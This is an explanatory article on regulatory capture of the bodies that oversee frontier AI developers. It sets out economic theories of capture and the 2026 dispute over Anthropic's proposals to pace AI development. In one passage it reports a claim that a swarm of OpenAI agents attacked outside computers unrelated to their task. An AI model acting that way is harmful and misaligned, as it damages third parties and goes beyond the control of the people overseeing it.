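# Regulatory capture of the bodies that oversee AI developers, and safeguards against it

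## What regulatory capture is and who oversees AI developers

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences the bodies meant to oversee it so that they serve the industry at the public's expense. Scholars began to describe it in the mid-twentieth century in American railways, broadcasting and trucking. Critics have since found it in banking, offshore drilling and medicine, and in the 2020s they began to warn of it in artificial intelligence. They worry mainly about frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

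Fast innovation, a gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms make capture easier in AI, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Von Knebel points out in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators also struggle to hire specialists because private employers pay more. They need the industry's knowledge to govern well, but asking for it exposes them to the industry's influence.

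### A test in two parts

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Outcomes include the content of a rule, the way officials enforce it, and the structure of the agency in charge. For example, a rule may be too weak or may keep newcomers out of a market, a regulator may spare one favoured company, or a legislature may leave an agency without the money to do its work.

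A company can influence a regulator without capturing it. If a developer's engineers tell a regulator that a proposed safety test misses a common way around a model's safeguards, and the regulator fixes the test, the company has shaped the rule in a way that benefits the public. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation of this kind inevitable and desirable.

Bad policy alone is not capture either. Suppose legislators write a safety law that applies only to models above a certain size, and smaller models soon turn out to be dangerous. The developers save money and the public loses protection, but the legislators made the mistake without any company's involvement.

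Real regulatory failures usually have several causes, and only the part of a failure that industry caused counts as capture. Many commentators consider the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a prime example of a captured regulator. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, cite research by Christopher Carrigan that complicates this view. Industry did put pressure on the agency, but voters and elected politicians also pushed it in a pro-industry direction and gave it aims that may have been incompatible.

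The two-part test also applies whether the industry pushes for stricter or weaker rules. Most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" in the sense of the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article described established firms using strict rules to shut out competitors. Wei and colleagues count lobbying for weaker rules too, if it succeeds and the public suffers. Under their test, the complaint that AI rules shut out competitors and the complaint that lobbying has weakened them are both claims of capture, and deciding between them requires evidence.

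AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* treats capture even more broadly. It describes 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and also covers the industry's control of the public narrative about AI. Under the two-part test, however, changing the public conversation does not count as capture until the change reaches policy.

### What counts as proof

A definition does not settle how anyone could know that capture has happened. The standard most often cited is that of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore supply:

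- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for a critic to show it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent on the industry's part, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable share of the shift.

People who allege capture often skip the last requirement and point to a motive or a benefit instead. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a letter that the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president in 1892. Olney advised against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator, because he expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that this happened. But Olney, who had an interest in the matter, was making a prediction, which doesn't show how the commission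 actually behaved.

The fact that an industry benefits from a regulation is also poor evidence of capture. The economist Roger Noll observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed the decision to established stations trying to keep out rivals. Moss and Carpenter report that Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the historical record and found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

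This standard is very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the regulation of American airlines by the now defunct Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but even there they call proof of the industry's causal role elusive. They accept that their standard will miss some real capture, but think false alarms are the more common error. At a panel covered by The Regulatory Review, the law professor Sidney Shapiro argued for a looser standard, under which capture can at least be inferred when an agency frequently adopts rules that favour the companies it regulates. The difference matters a good deal for AI because most information about industry influence is not public, so a standard that requires proof of intent will often leave capture unproven, whether or not it occurred. Shapiro's standard seems better suited to deciding where to investigate than to reaching a verdict.

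The public interest is also hard to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes as the standard, so that capture happens when special interests pull policy away from what the legislature intended. The United States largely lacks that standard for AI, since Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The European Union has the AI Act, but a statute is a poor standard if companies helped to skew it while legislators were writing it. Anyone who alleges capture of AI policy therefore has to argue for some account of the public interest, and experts do not share one. Those interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

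### Strong and weak capture

Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence makes a regulation less useful but still better for the public than no regulation. They call it strong when the damage is so great that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new law and agency.

Moss and Carpenter express the difference between weak and strong capture in algebra. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss due to capture. The regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some cutoff η, which is zero if any net gain is enough. Capture is strong once B − K − C falls below η. For a rule with benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a cutoff of zero, capture that destroys 15 is weak because it leaves a net gain of 25, while capture that destroys 50 is strong because it leaves a net loss of 10.

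The distinction therefore depends on the result for the public, not on how much control the industry has. A very valuable rule can still do good despite heavy interference, while a marginal rule may become harmful after one small concession. In practice, greater industry control probably goes with worse results for the public. Carpenter himself blurs the two in ProMarket, where he uses strong capture to mean that the industry in effect writes and carries out the policy.

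Strong and weak capture call for different remedies. Stigler and many who followed him took capture as a reason to deregulate, which may be right for strong capture, but weak capture calls for repairing the regulator. Where companies have captured a regulator in order to weaken it, abolishing the rules would give them what they wanted, so Carpenter and Moss recommend replacing the regulator instead. They suspect that strong capture is rare, but their evidence comes mostly from American government agencies, which are kept in check by courts, public comment periods and a watchful press. Several of the bodies that oversee AI developers are private and lack most of these defences.

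### How influence travels

Wei and colleagues distinguish 15 mechanisms by which an industry can act on policy. The main ones are these:

- Lobbying. Companies and their trade associations put their case directly to officials, in private meetings, public hearings, dinners and court filings.
- Donations. A company pays into a politician's campaign or gives gifts. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided" regulation of technology.
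- The revolving door, meaning the movement of staff between an industry and its overseers. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it.
- Agenda-setting. A company steers officials towards some problems and away from others, for instance by arguing that rules should fall on the businesses that use a model and spare the company that built it. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named this channel most often.
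- Control of information. A company withholds facts from officials or shows them only the flattering ones. It can also bury an agency in more comments than its staff can read. Agenda-setting and control of information together make up information capture, in which the overseer depends on facts and framing that the industry supplies.
- Shared culture. Officials more readily adopt the views of people they regard as their own kind, know socially or look up to. A legislator who likes to appear beside the heads of a fashionable industry may absorb their opinions without any pressure.
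- Influence through others. A company funds a university laboratory, pays for media content or grows close to the private auditor that checks its work, and these intermediaries then sway officials or the public.

A channel of industry influence may do no harm. For example, the evidence on the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which would give regulators a reason to be strict. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to the industry in their final year in office.

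Shared culture raises a different difficulty because it can influence officials without anyone planning it. Wei and colleagues count as capture cases in which companies merely take advantage of existing social ties. Carpenter and Moss count a shift in the intellectual climate as capture only if firms set out to produce it for their own benefit. An official who admires AI executives unprompted, and goes easy on them, might be captured by Wei and colleagues' account but would not be by Carpenter and Moss's.

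### Who oversees AI developers, and with what powers

Five kinds of body set rules for AI developers, test their models or can restrain them. What each can compel varies widely.

Legislatures and regulators have the force of law behind them. The EU's AI Office, for example, can hold developers to the AI Act. In the United States, some states, including California, have AI laws in force, but federal powers are unsettled. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for developers to give the government early access to their models for up to 30 days. The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Yet CNA reported that in the same month the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so the government could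 evidently stop a model without a federal AI statute.

Several proposals before Congress would put such powers into law but differ on who should hold them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A draft that Anthropic has circulated would let only a federal judge halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

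Government testing institutes examine models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that none of the three had regulatory powers. They did research, worked on standards and brought governments and companies together. Some analysts already worried that the institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would go further by making developers submit certain systems to the National Security Agency before release.

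Standards bodies write technical specifications, such as those for testing a model or documenting its risks. They cannot make a company comply. A standard becomes binding when lawmakers or a regulator adopt it, so a company that helps draft standards may in effect be drafting regulation.

Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are organisations separate from the developer that test its models or review its safety practices. They have no legal power over the developer, and what they see depends on the access it gives them. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to report an imminent grave risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could still pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

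Company boards and trusts oversee a developer from within, and their decisions don't bind rival companies. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive or stop a release, which most outsiders cannot do. A trust acts indirectly by choosing directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does.

An oversight body that cannot compel access must ask developers for it, which gives them leverage over the body even if nobody lobbies or bribes anyone. How far capture threatens the oversight of AI depends on four disputed questions. The first is whether AI companies have pushed for stricter rules, which would burden smaller rivals, or weaker ones, which would spare themselves. The second is whether those who test AI models are independent of the companies that build them. The third is which safeguards have worked in industries that have had inspectors for much longer, and which of those would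 carry over to AI. The fourth is whether measures that developers do not control, such as independent evidence of whether a product helps or harms its users, change what the companies release.

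## The view that regulation ends up protecting the largest AI companies

Many critics of AI regulation expect it to help the largest companies it restrains. They argue that a large developer can pay for lawyers, audits and safety staff but a new competitor may not be able to, so the rules protect the companies already at the top. The argument comes from economists who studied oil, airlines and trucking in the 1960s and 1970s, when most economists still assumed that governments regulated to correct market failures.

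### Regulation as something an industry acquires

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. The state can coerce people, which no company can do. An industry might want to use that power to obtain cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restrictions on substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices.

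Keeping out new competitors is often worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy. When Stigler wrote, the United States limited oil imports by quota, which cost consumers about $5 billion in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash could have provided the industry with the same benefit. Stigler thought refiners still preferred the quotas because a cash subsidy would have attracted newcomers, and refiners would have had to share it with them.

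Stigler's best-known example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that decided which airlines could fly between American states. By 1971 it had not allowed a single new trunk line, meaning a major long-distance carrier, since its creation in 1938. Stigler also looked for industry influence in the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the 48 states, limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, because trucks competed less well on those routes.

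His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. The size and location of each occupation explained little of the variation in which states licensed it first, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the line about acquired regulation as the main example.

### Why five companies can beat 100 million people

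A rule that harms most voters may still pass in a democracy. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965): small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to each of five companies and costs 100 million people $10 each. The companies gain $500 million and the public loses $1 billion, so the rule does more harm than good. If a lobbying campaign for the rule costs $20 million, any one of the companies could pay for it alone and still gain $80 million. To fund an equal campaign against the rule, two million people would have to give $10 each, which is everything the rule would cost them. Each of them would also know that one donation won't decide the outcome, and that they will benefit if the campaign succeeds whether or not they gave. Most won't learn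 that the rule exists, because finding out would take more than $10 worth of their time.

Companies can also leave the campaigning to others. If the same $500 million were spread over 5,000 small firms, each would have $100,000 at stake and none would fund the campaign alone. Stigler therefore guessed that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can invest in legislation. Frontier AI is very concentrated. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of the models that other companies' products run on.

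### What politicians hold back

The example leaves out the politician, who needs votes as well as money. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put that politician at the centre of a mathematical model. If N people can vote and a rule benefits n of them, the politician's majority is

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here f is the net probability that someone who gains from the rule supports the politician, and h is the net probability that someone who loses from it opposes them. As the industry's benefit grows, supporters become keener but the losers become angrier. The politician therefore increases the benefit only until the next dollar would lose as many votes as it wins. In the example above, few people would notice losing $10, but if each person lost $200, a rival candidate could campaign on it.

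The industry thus gains less than it could as a perfectly organised cartel. The politician can also gain by treating members of the same group differently, so some producers may lose from a rule that benefits most of the industry. Peltzman concluded that regulators will not serve a single economic interest exclusively, and reported that Stigler had reached the same conclusion.

American trucking shows how the balance can shift. Peltzman, in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), recalls sitting on a government committee that wanted more competition in freight transport. In 1971 Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, told the committee to drop the idea because most House members had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts. A few years later, as president, Ford made the same reform a top priority. Inflation had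 made falling prices popular, and Congress was paying billions to keep a bankrupt railway running. Every item on the committee's 1971 agenda became law within about five years.

The same essay concedes that Stigler's theory does a poor job of explaining how regulation begins. Industries often resist new rules, perhaps more often than they seek them, and gain influence once an agency exists and they have learned to deal with it. If AI follows this pattern, a company's influence over the agency some years later may be better evidence of capture than its attitude to the bill.

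### Moral allies and costlier rivals

Industries also have more success getting a rule they want when a respectable group wants it too. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) takes its title from laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition. The two groups did not need to work together. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s and was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he and his colleagues would succeed in removing costly rules.

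A company may support a costly rule if it costs competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Lancieri and colleagues cite Hewlett Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls for this reason. Even a good rule can have this effect without any company seeking it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples: the requirement that drug companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to close.

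Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay for a safety audit costing $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half for a startup with $10 million. If the startup gives up when it would otherwise have taken $50 million of profit from the large company, the large company is $45 million better off after paying for its own audit.

### The case against Anthropic's proposals

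The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and the leading developers to the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that the developers want protection from competition. It says that quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind. It would prefer to rely on insurers, voluntary standards bodies and competing private certifiers, which would lose customers if their assurances proved worthless.

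In September 2026 the argument found a specific target. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that had nothing to do with their task. He proposed three steps:

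- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that evaluators confirm this. By November he was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

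David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in the Washington Examiner. He called the September plan another attempt at regulatory capture and told its supporters to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He also disputed that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, was independent.

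The commentator Erick Erickson developed the charge in a column for Townhall. He argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot. Liability for harm grows with what a product does, and Amodei's essay doesn't mention it. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public after years of losses, so a barrier against competitors would be "the cheapest advantage available". Erickson disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written almost the whole column and had concluded that the campaign looked like capture. This conclusion is poor evidence, since a chatbot's answer depends heavily on what its user asks and shows it.

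Erickson thinks Meta is the competitor with the most to lose because of its open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. He puts them about four months behind the best closed models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, and predicts that heavy regulation will stifle new companies. Miller, in *Anthropic Armageddon*, expects the next breakthroughs to come from small developers rather than established ones, and warns against letting a chief executive build a "protective moat" around a business.

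Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture", arguing that large companies have no need to capture rules of which they are the "father". This is closer to Stigler's view than it sounds, because Stigler wrote of industries acquiring regulation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that his 1971 article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Carney places the companies' influence at the creation of the rules, but the argument still needs evidence that they brought the rules about and that the public is worse off. If Peltzman is right that industries often resist new regulation, we can't assume that the companies were behind the rules.

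### Cartel or safety agreement

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply, and a joint slowdown could closely resemble such an agreement. Each company would save the money it would otherwise spend racing the others, and customers would wait longer for better models. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his second step as depending on an antitrust waiver. Erickson treats this as the strongest evidence for Sacks's charge, because it shows the head of a dominant firm asking for government help to talk to his competitors about how fast each will move.

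Some lawyers who favour cooperation on safety see the same legal problem and want to solve it. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages developers from working together on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those that fix prices, and judge others under a "rule of reason" that weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Another Lawfare article proposes official guidance that would place good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would help companies share test results, but it would help less with an agreement on how fast to develop products.

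Congress could also set the pace itself. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, since it would bind even those unwilling to cooperate. The companies would then not need a private agreement, but Stigler's worry would remain, because an industry that cannot legally form a cartel may want the state to run one on its behalf.

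Whether that would be capture depends on how dangerous faster AI development is. If Amodei is right about the danger, a slowdown could benefit the public on balance even though it also suits the leading companies, and it would then not be capture, which requires harm to the public interest. If he has exaggerated the danger, the same law would protect incumbents with little benefit to the public. The economics of lobbying can explain why companies might support the law in either case, but it can't establish whether he is right.

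### Whether exempting small firms is enough

Sacks repeated the capture charge in August 2026 on a podcast he co-hosts, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei answered his critics that month on X, in a post kept by The Code/X Archive. He notes that SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and says that Anthropic objected to a lower threshold in an earlier bill. The government tests that Anthropic favours would be stricter for frontier models than for others. The form of pacing it prefers would slow only the best models, which he says would hurt the leading companies and help their challengers, including open models.

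An exemption for small companies reverses the audit example, since the large company pays $5 million and the startup pays nothing. Erickson warns that if Congress bases a federal approval process on model size, Anthropic will meet the threshold and startups won't. But under a law built like SB 53, startups below the threshold would be exempt from the duty. Meta, the competitor Erickson worries about most, could afford the audits, since by his own figures it made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025.

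Stigler's data also show small firms benefiting from regulation. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler explained that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. His theory therefore predicts that regulation will benefit established firms at the expense of newcomers, but not that the largest firms will always benefit most.

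Exemptions don't fully answer the argument, however. A startup that grows past the threshold takes on the full cost of compliance just as it becomes a serious competitor. Legislators can also lower the threshold later, when the public is paying less attention. And if regulation limits how fast companies can advance only at the frontier, challengers could catch up with the leaders but not overtake them.

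An exemption also doesn't settle what happens to the companies above the line. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of three AI companies wanted bodies that could certify developers' compliance and limit access to models they judged too dangerous. Such a body would have some of the Civil Aeronautics Board's power to keep a company out of the market. The comparison is limited, because a newcomer with a safe model ought to pass a safety test, whereas an airline had to convince the board that the public needed another carrier. But a biased official could still apply the test more harshly to newcomers.

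### Entry barriers when training costs billions

An audit is a small expense for a company that wants to compete at the frontier. A $5 million audit would add 0.25% to the cost of a $2 billion training run, which is unlikely to deter investors willing to fund the run. Capital is the larger obstacle. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) puts spending on data centres and other AI infrastructure at about $450 billion in 2025 and a projected $700 billion to $870 billion in 2026. The leading companies reached their position without a federal AI law to protect them, which supports Amodei's claim that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation.

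The R Street Institute's evidence of fierce competition is consistent with this, because a few very rich companies can keep overtaking one another while hardly any new ones join them.

A small developer that adapts an open model for hospitals might spend $1 million on the work, and a $5 million audit would end the project. The argument that regulation protects incumbents is therefore strongest against rules that reach such developers, or that make the publisher of an open model responsible for what others do with it, and weakest against rules that apply only to companies already spending billions.

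Delay could matter more than the audit fee. A company with large reserves can wait several months for approval, while a startup may run out of money. The length of the delay depends partly on how the rules are designed. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter or so, instead of before each release. She is concerned that commercial pressure would rush any check before release, but regular assessments would also reduce the wait.

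Some regulation would make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Ramzanali and Wheeler warn that the dominant developers can give their own applications better prices or faster service than they give startups that depend on their models. Ramzanali and Wheeler would ban unjust discrimination of this kind. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, propose a new agency that would both promote competition and enforce safety testing.

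### Audits or liability

The academic paper *Law Proofing the Future* supports Erickson's preference for liability. It argues that laws written for a particular technology entrench incumbents, and that courts can handle most harms from AI with the general law of negligence, fraud and contract. But the Washington Examiner opinion article that quotes Sacks lists new liability costs among the barriers it says Anthropic is raising against smaller rivals. Both sides oppose Anthropic but disagree about whom liability would hurt.

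Whether liability favours the largest AI companies depends on which of its costs is considered. Compensation for ordinary harm grows with sales. If a model causes an average of ten cents of harm per user, a company with 100 million users owes $10 million and one with 100,000 users owes $10,000. Legal defence is closer to a fixed cost, and spending $3 million to defend a lawsuit could bankrupt the smaller company even if it won. Insurance would help, but an insurer may charge a new company more because it has no track record.

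For very large harms, the threat of liability gives a startup less reason for care than it gives a rich competitor, because a startup with $20 million in assets cannot pay a $1 billion judgment. Even the richest developer could not compensate the victims of the worst disasters that Amodei describes. Liability probably puts a heavier burden on incumbents than a flat audit fee would, at least for everyday harms. But it comes after the damage, and audits exist partly to prevent damage that no one could pay for. Amodei's essay is about the pace of development, so his silence about liability is weak evidence of a motive.

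### Accusers with a stake

Several of the people who allege capture would profit from lighter rules. Sacks is an investor, and so is Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI startups. Andreessen has said that Biden administration officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" and that he should not fund startups. If accurate, his account would be direct evidence that officials meant to protect incumbents. But PJ Media reports only his side of the meetings, and the policy he described threatened his business.

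Anthropic's stake is at least as large. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the AI race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and that it was preparing its share sale with talk of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf still objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he calls a race among unregulated companies a recipe for the worst outcomes.

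## The view that industry influence leaves AI rules too weak

An industry can also influence regulation by weakening it, which Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss say it occurs when organised firms make regulation less robust than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. Companies then save money because officials write a lenient rule, apply it narrowly or fail to enforce it, whereas in the kind of capture Stigler described, they use a strict rule against their rivals.

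Companies can benefit from weaker regulation even when nobody repeals a law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. Some banks also chose their markets or legal form to answer to the least rigorous regulator. A federal AI agency could likewise weaken regulation by overriding stricter state laws and putting little in their place. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by an agency is more likely to be capture than deregulation by a legislature, whose members must face voters.

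Moss and Carpenter believe that industry pressure to reduce regulation is probably now much more common than pressure to expand it. One likely reason is that companies can more easily agree to push for less regulation, since lower costs can help them all, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

### What a regulator's silence is worth

A legislature often depends on its regulator for information about an industry. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991), Laffont and Tirole built a mathematical model of how a company could exploit this dependence. The model has a firm, a regulator and Congress.

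The firm is a monopoly, and Congress pays its costs. The firm may be naturally efficient or inefficient, and its managers can lower its costs by working harder. Congress sees the final cost but doesn't know how much effort reduced it. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, do little work and collect a payment that Congress intended for hard work.

Suppose an efficient firm starts with a cost of $6 per unit and an inefficient firm with a cost of $10. Cutting the unit cost by e dollars takes effort worth e²/2 million dollars. Congress wants even an inefficient firm to reach $5, so it offers $12.5 million, which just covers the effort of cutting $5. An efficient firm can reach the same target by cutting $1, which takes effort worth $0.5 million. If it collects the $12.5 million, it gets $12 million more than its effort was worth.

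The regulator investigates the firm and sometimes obtains proof of which type it is. The regulator can hide this proof but can't forge it. If it shows Congress that the firm is efficient, Congress stops overpaying and the firm loses its $12 million. The firm knows what the regulator has found, and would spend up to $12 million to have the regulator report finding nothing.

The firm doesn't have to offer a bribe. Laffont and Tirole also mention future jobs, personal relationships, donations to politicians who have power over the agency, and simply not criticising the agency in public. These are wasteful ways to pay someone, and a bribe carries legal risks, so the model assumes that giving the regulator $1 of value costs the firm $(1 + λ). The regulator reports honestly if

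(1 + λ) × R ≥ S

Here R is the extra pay the regulator receives for reporting the proof, and S is the firm's stake in hiding it. To buy the regulator's silence, the firm must make up for the lost R, which isn't worth doing if it costs S or more. Suppose S is $12 million and λ is 1, so each dollar of value to the regulator costs the firm two. R must then be at least $6 million to deter the firm. If R were only $5 million, the firm could compensate the regulator at a cost of $10 million and still be $2 million better off.

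Congress can also reduce S, the efficient firm's stake, by accepting a unit cost of $6. An inefficient firm then needs $8 million for its effort, while an efficient firm needs to make no effort. The stake falls from $12 million to $8 million, so the reward for honesty can fall from $6 million to $4 million. The drawback is that an inefficient firm does less to cut its costs.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that Congress should both reward the regulator and reduce the firm's stake. Nobody then pays a bribe, so an investigator who looked only for illicit payments would find nothing wrong. But the public is still worse off than if the firm could not influence the regulator, because Congress has to spend money and weaken incentives to prevent bribery.

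The same reasoning can apply to a regulator that finds a dangerous ability in an AI model. Suppose λ is 3 and reporting the finding would delay a release, costing the developer $100 million. The reward for honesty would have to be $25 million, far more than any government would pay an official. If a second tester had a 75% chance of finding and reporting the same danger, the first tester's silence would be worth only $25 million to the developer, and the reward would fall to $6.25 million. That is still a lot, but λ also reflects conscience and the fear of prosecution. For an official who would be ashamed to accept a favour, λ may be so high that no special reward is necessary.

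A company may influence officials more effectively with job offers than with secret payments. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) show in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that hiring former officials lets a company demonstrate publicly that it rewards leniency. They find that a blanket ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that makes permission depend on what the official reported.

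Laffont and Tirole find that a strong lobby opposed to the industry can make regulatory capture worse. Their model includes environmentalists who want the firm to produce less, and who sometimes gain when the regulator hides information from Congress. As the environmentalists become more powerful, the firm's profit rises. This result depends heavily on the assumption that Congress can't shut the firm down. Laffont and Tirole also note that outside groups may help if they bring information of their own.

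Laffont and Tirole's model assumes that Congress wants what is best for the public, which they call an oversimplification. Carpenter and Moss object that Laffont and Tirole's later book developing the theory doesn't test it against evidence. The model is therefore more useful for designing safeguards than for showing that a particular regulator has kept quiet.

### Depending on the industry's facts

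Even a regulator with no wish to hide anything may know only what the industry has told it. Most people call this dependence information capture. The law professor Wendy Wagner, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), instead applies the term to the use of excessive information to gain control over a rule, and calls dependence on the industry "information symbiosis".

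American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law sets no limit on how much anyone can submit. Companies can send thousands of pages of technical detail, and an agency that overlooks an important point may lose in court. Public-interest groups can't afford to keep reading and responding, and they struggle to interest donors in obscure details. Many drop out, so officials hear mainly from the industry. Wagner argues that this can happen even if officials are determined to resist industry influence and companies aren't trying to manipulate them. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, because their definition requires intent.

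Regulators begin to depend on industry earlier, while they are still drafting rules. Wagner and two colleagues studied the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before it proposed a rule, the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry, 9 with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public-interest groups. In a separate study that Wagner cites, a corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document, including a draft regulation, and giving it to the agency before the agency had really started its own work. The official thought the document had "a tremendous impact".

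These examples show that industry had far more access than anyone else, but not that the rules became worse. Another official told the same researcher that without the industry's help, the agency would write "rules that are ridiculous" because it didn't fully understand what it was regulating.

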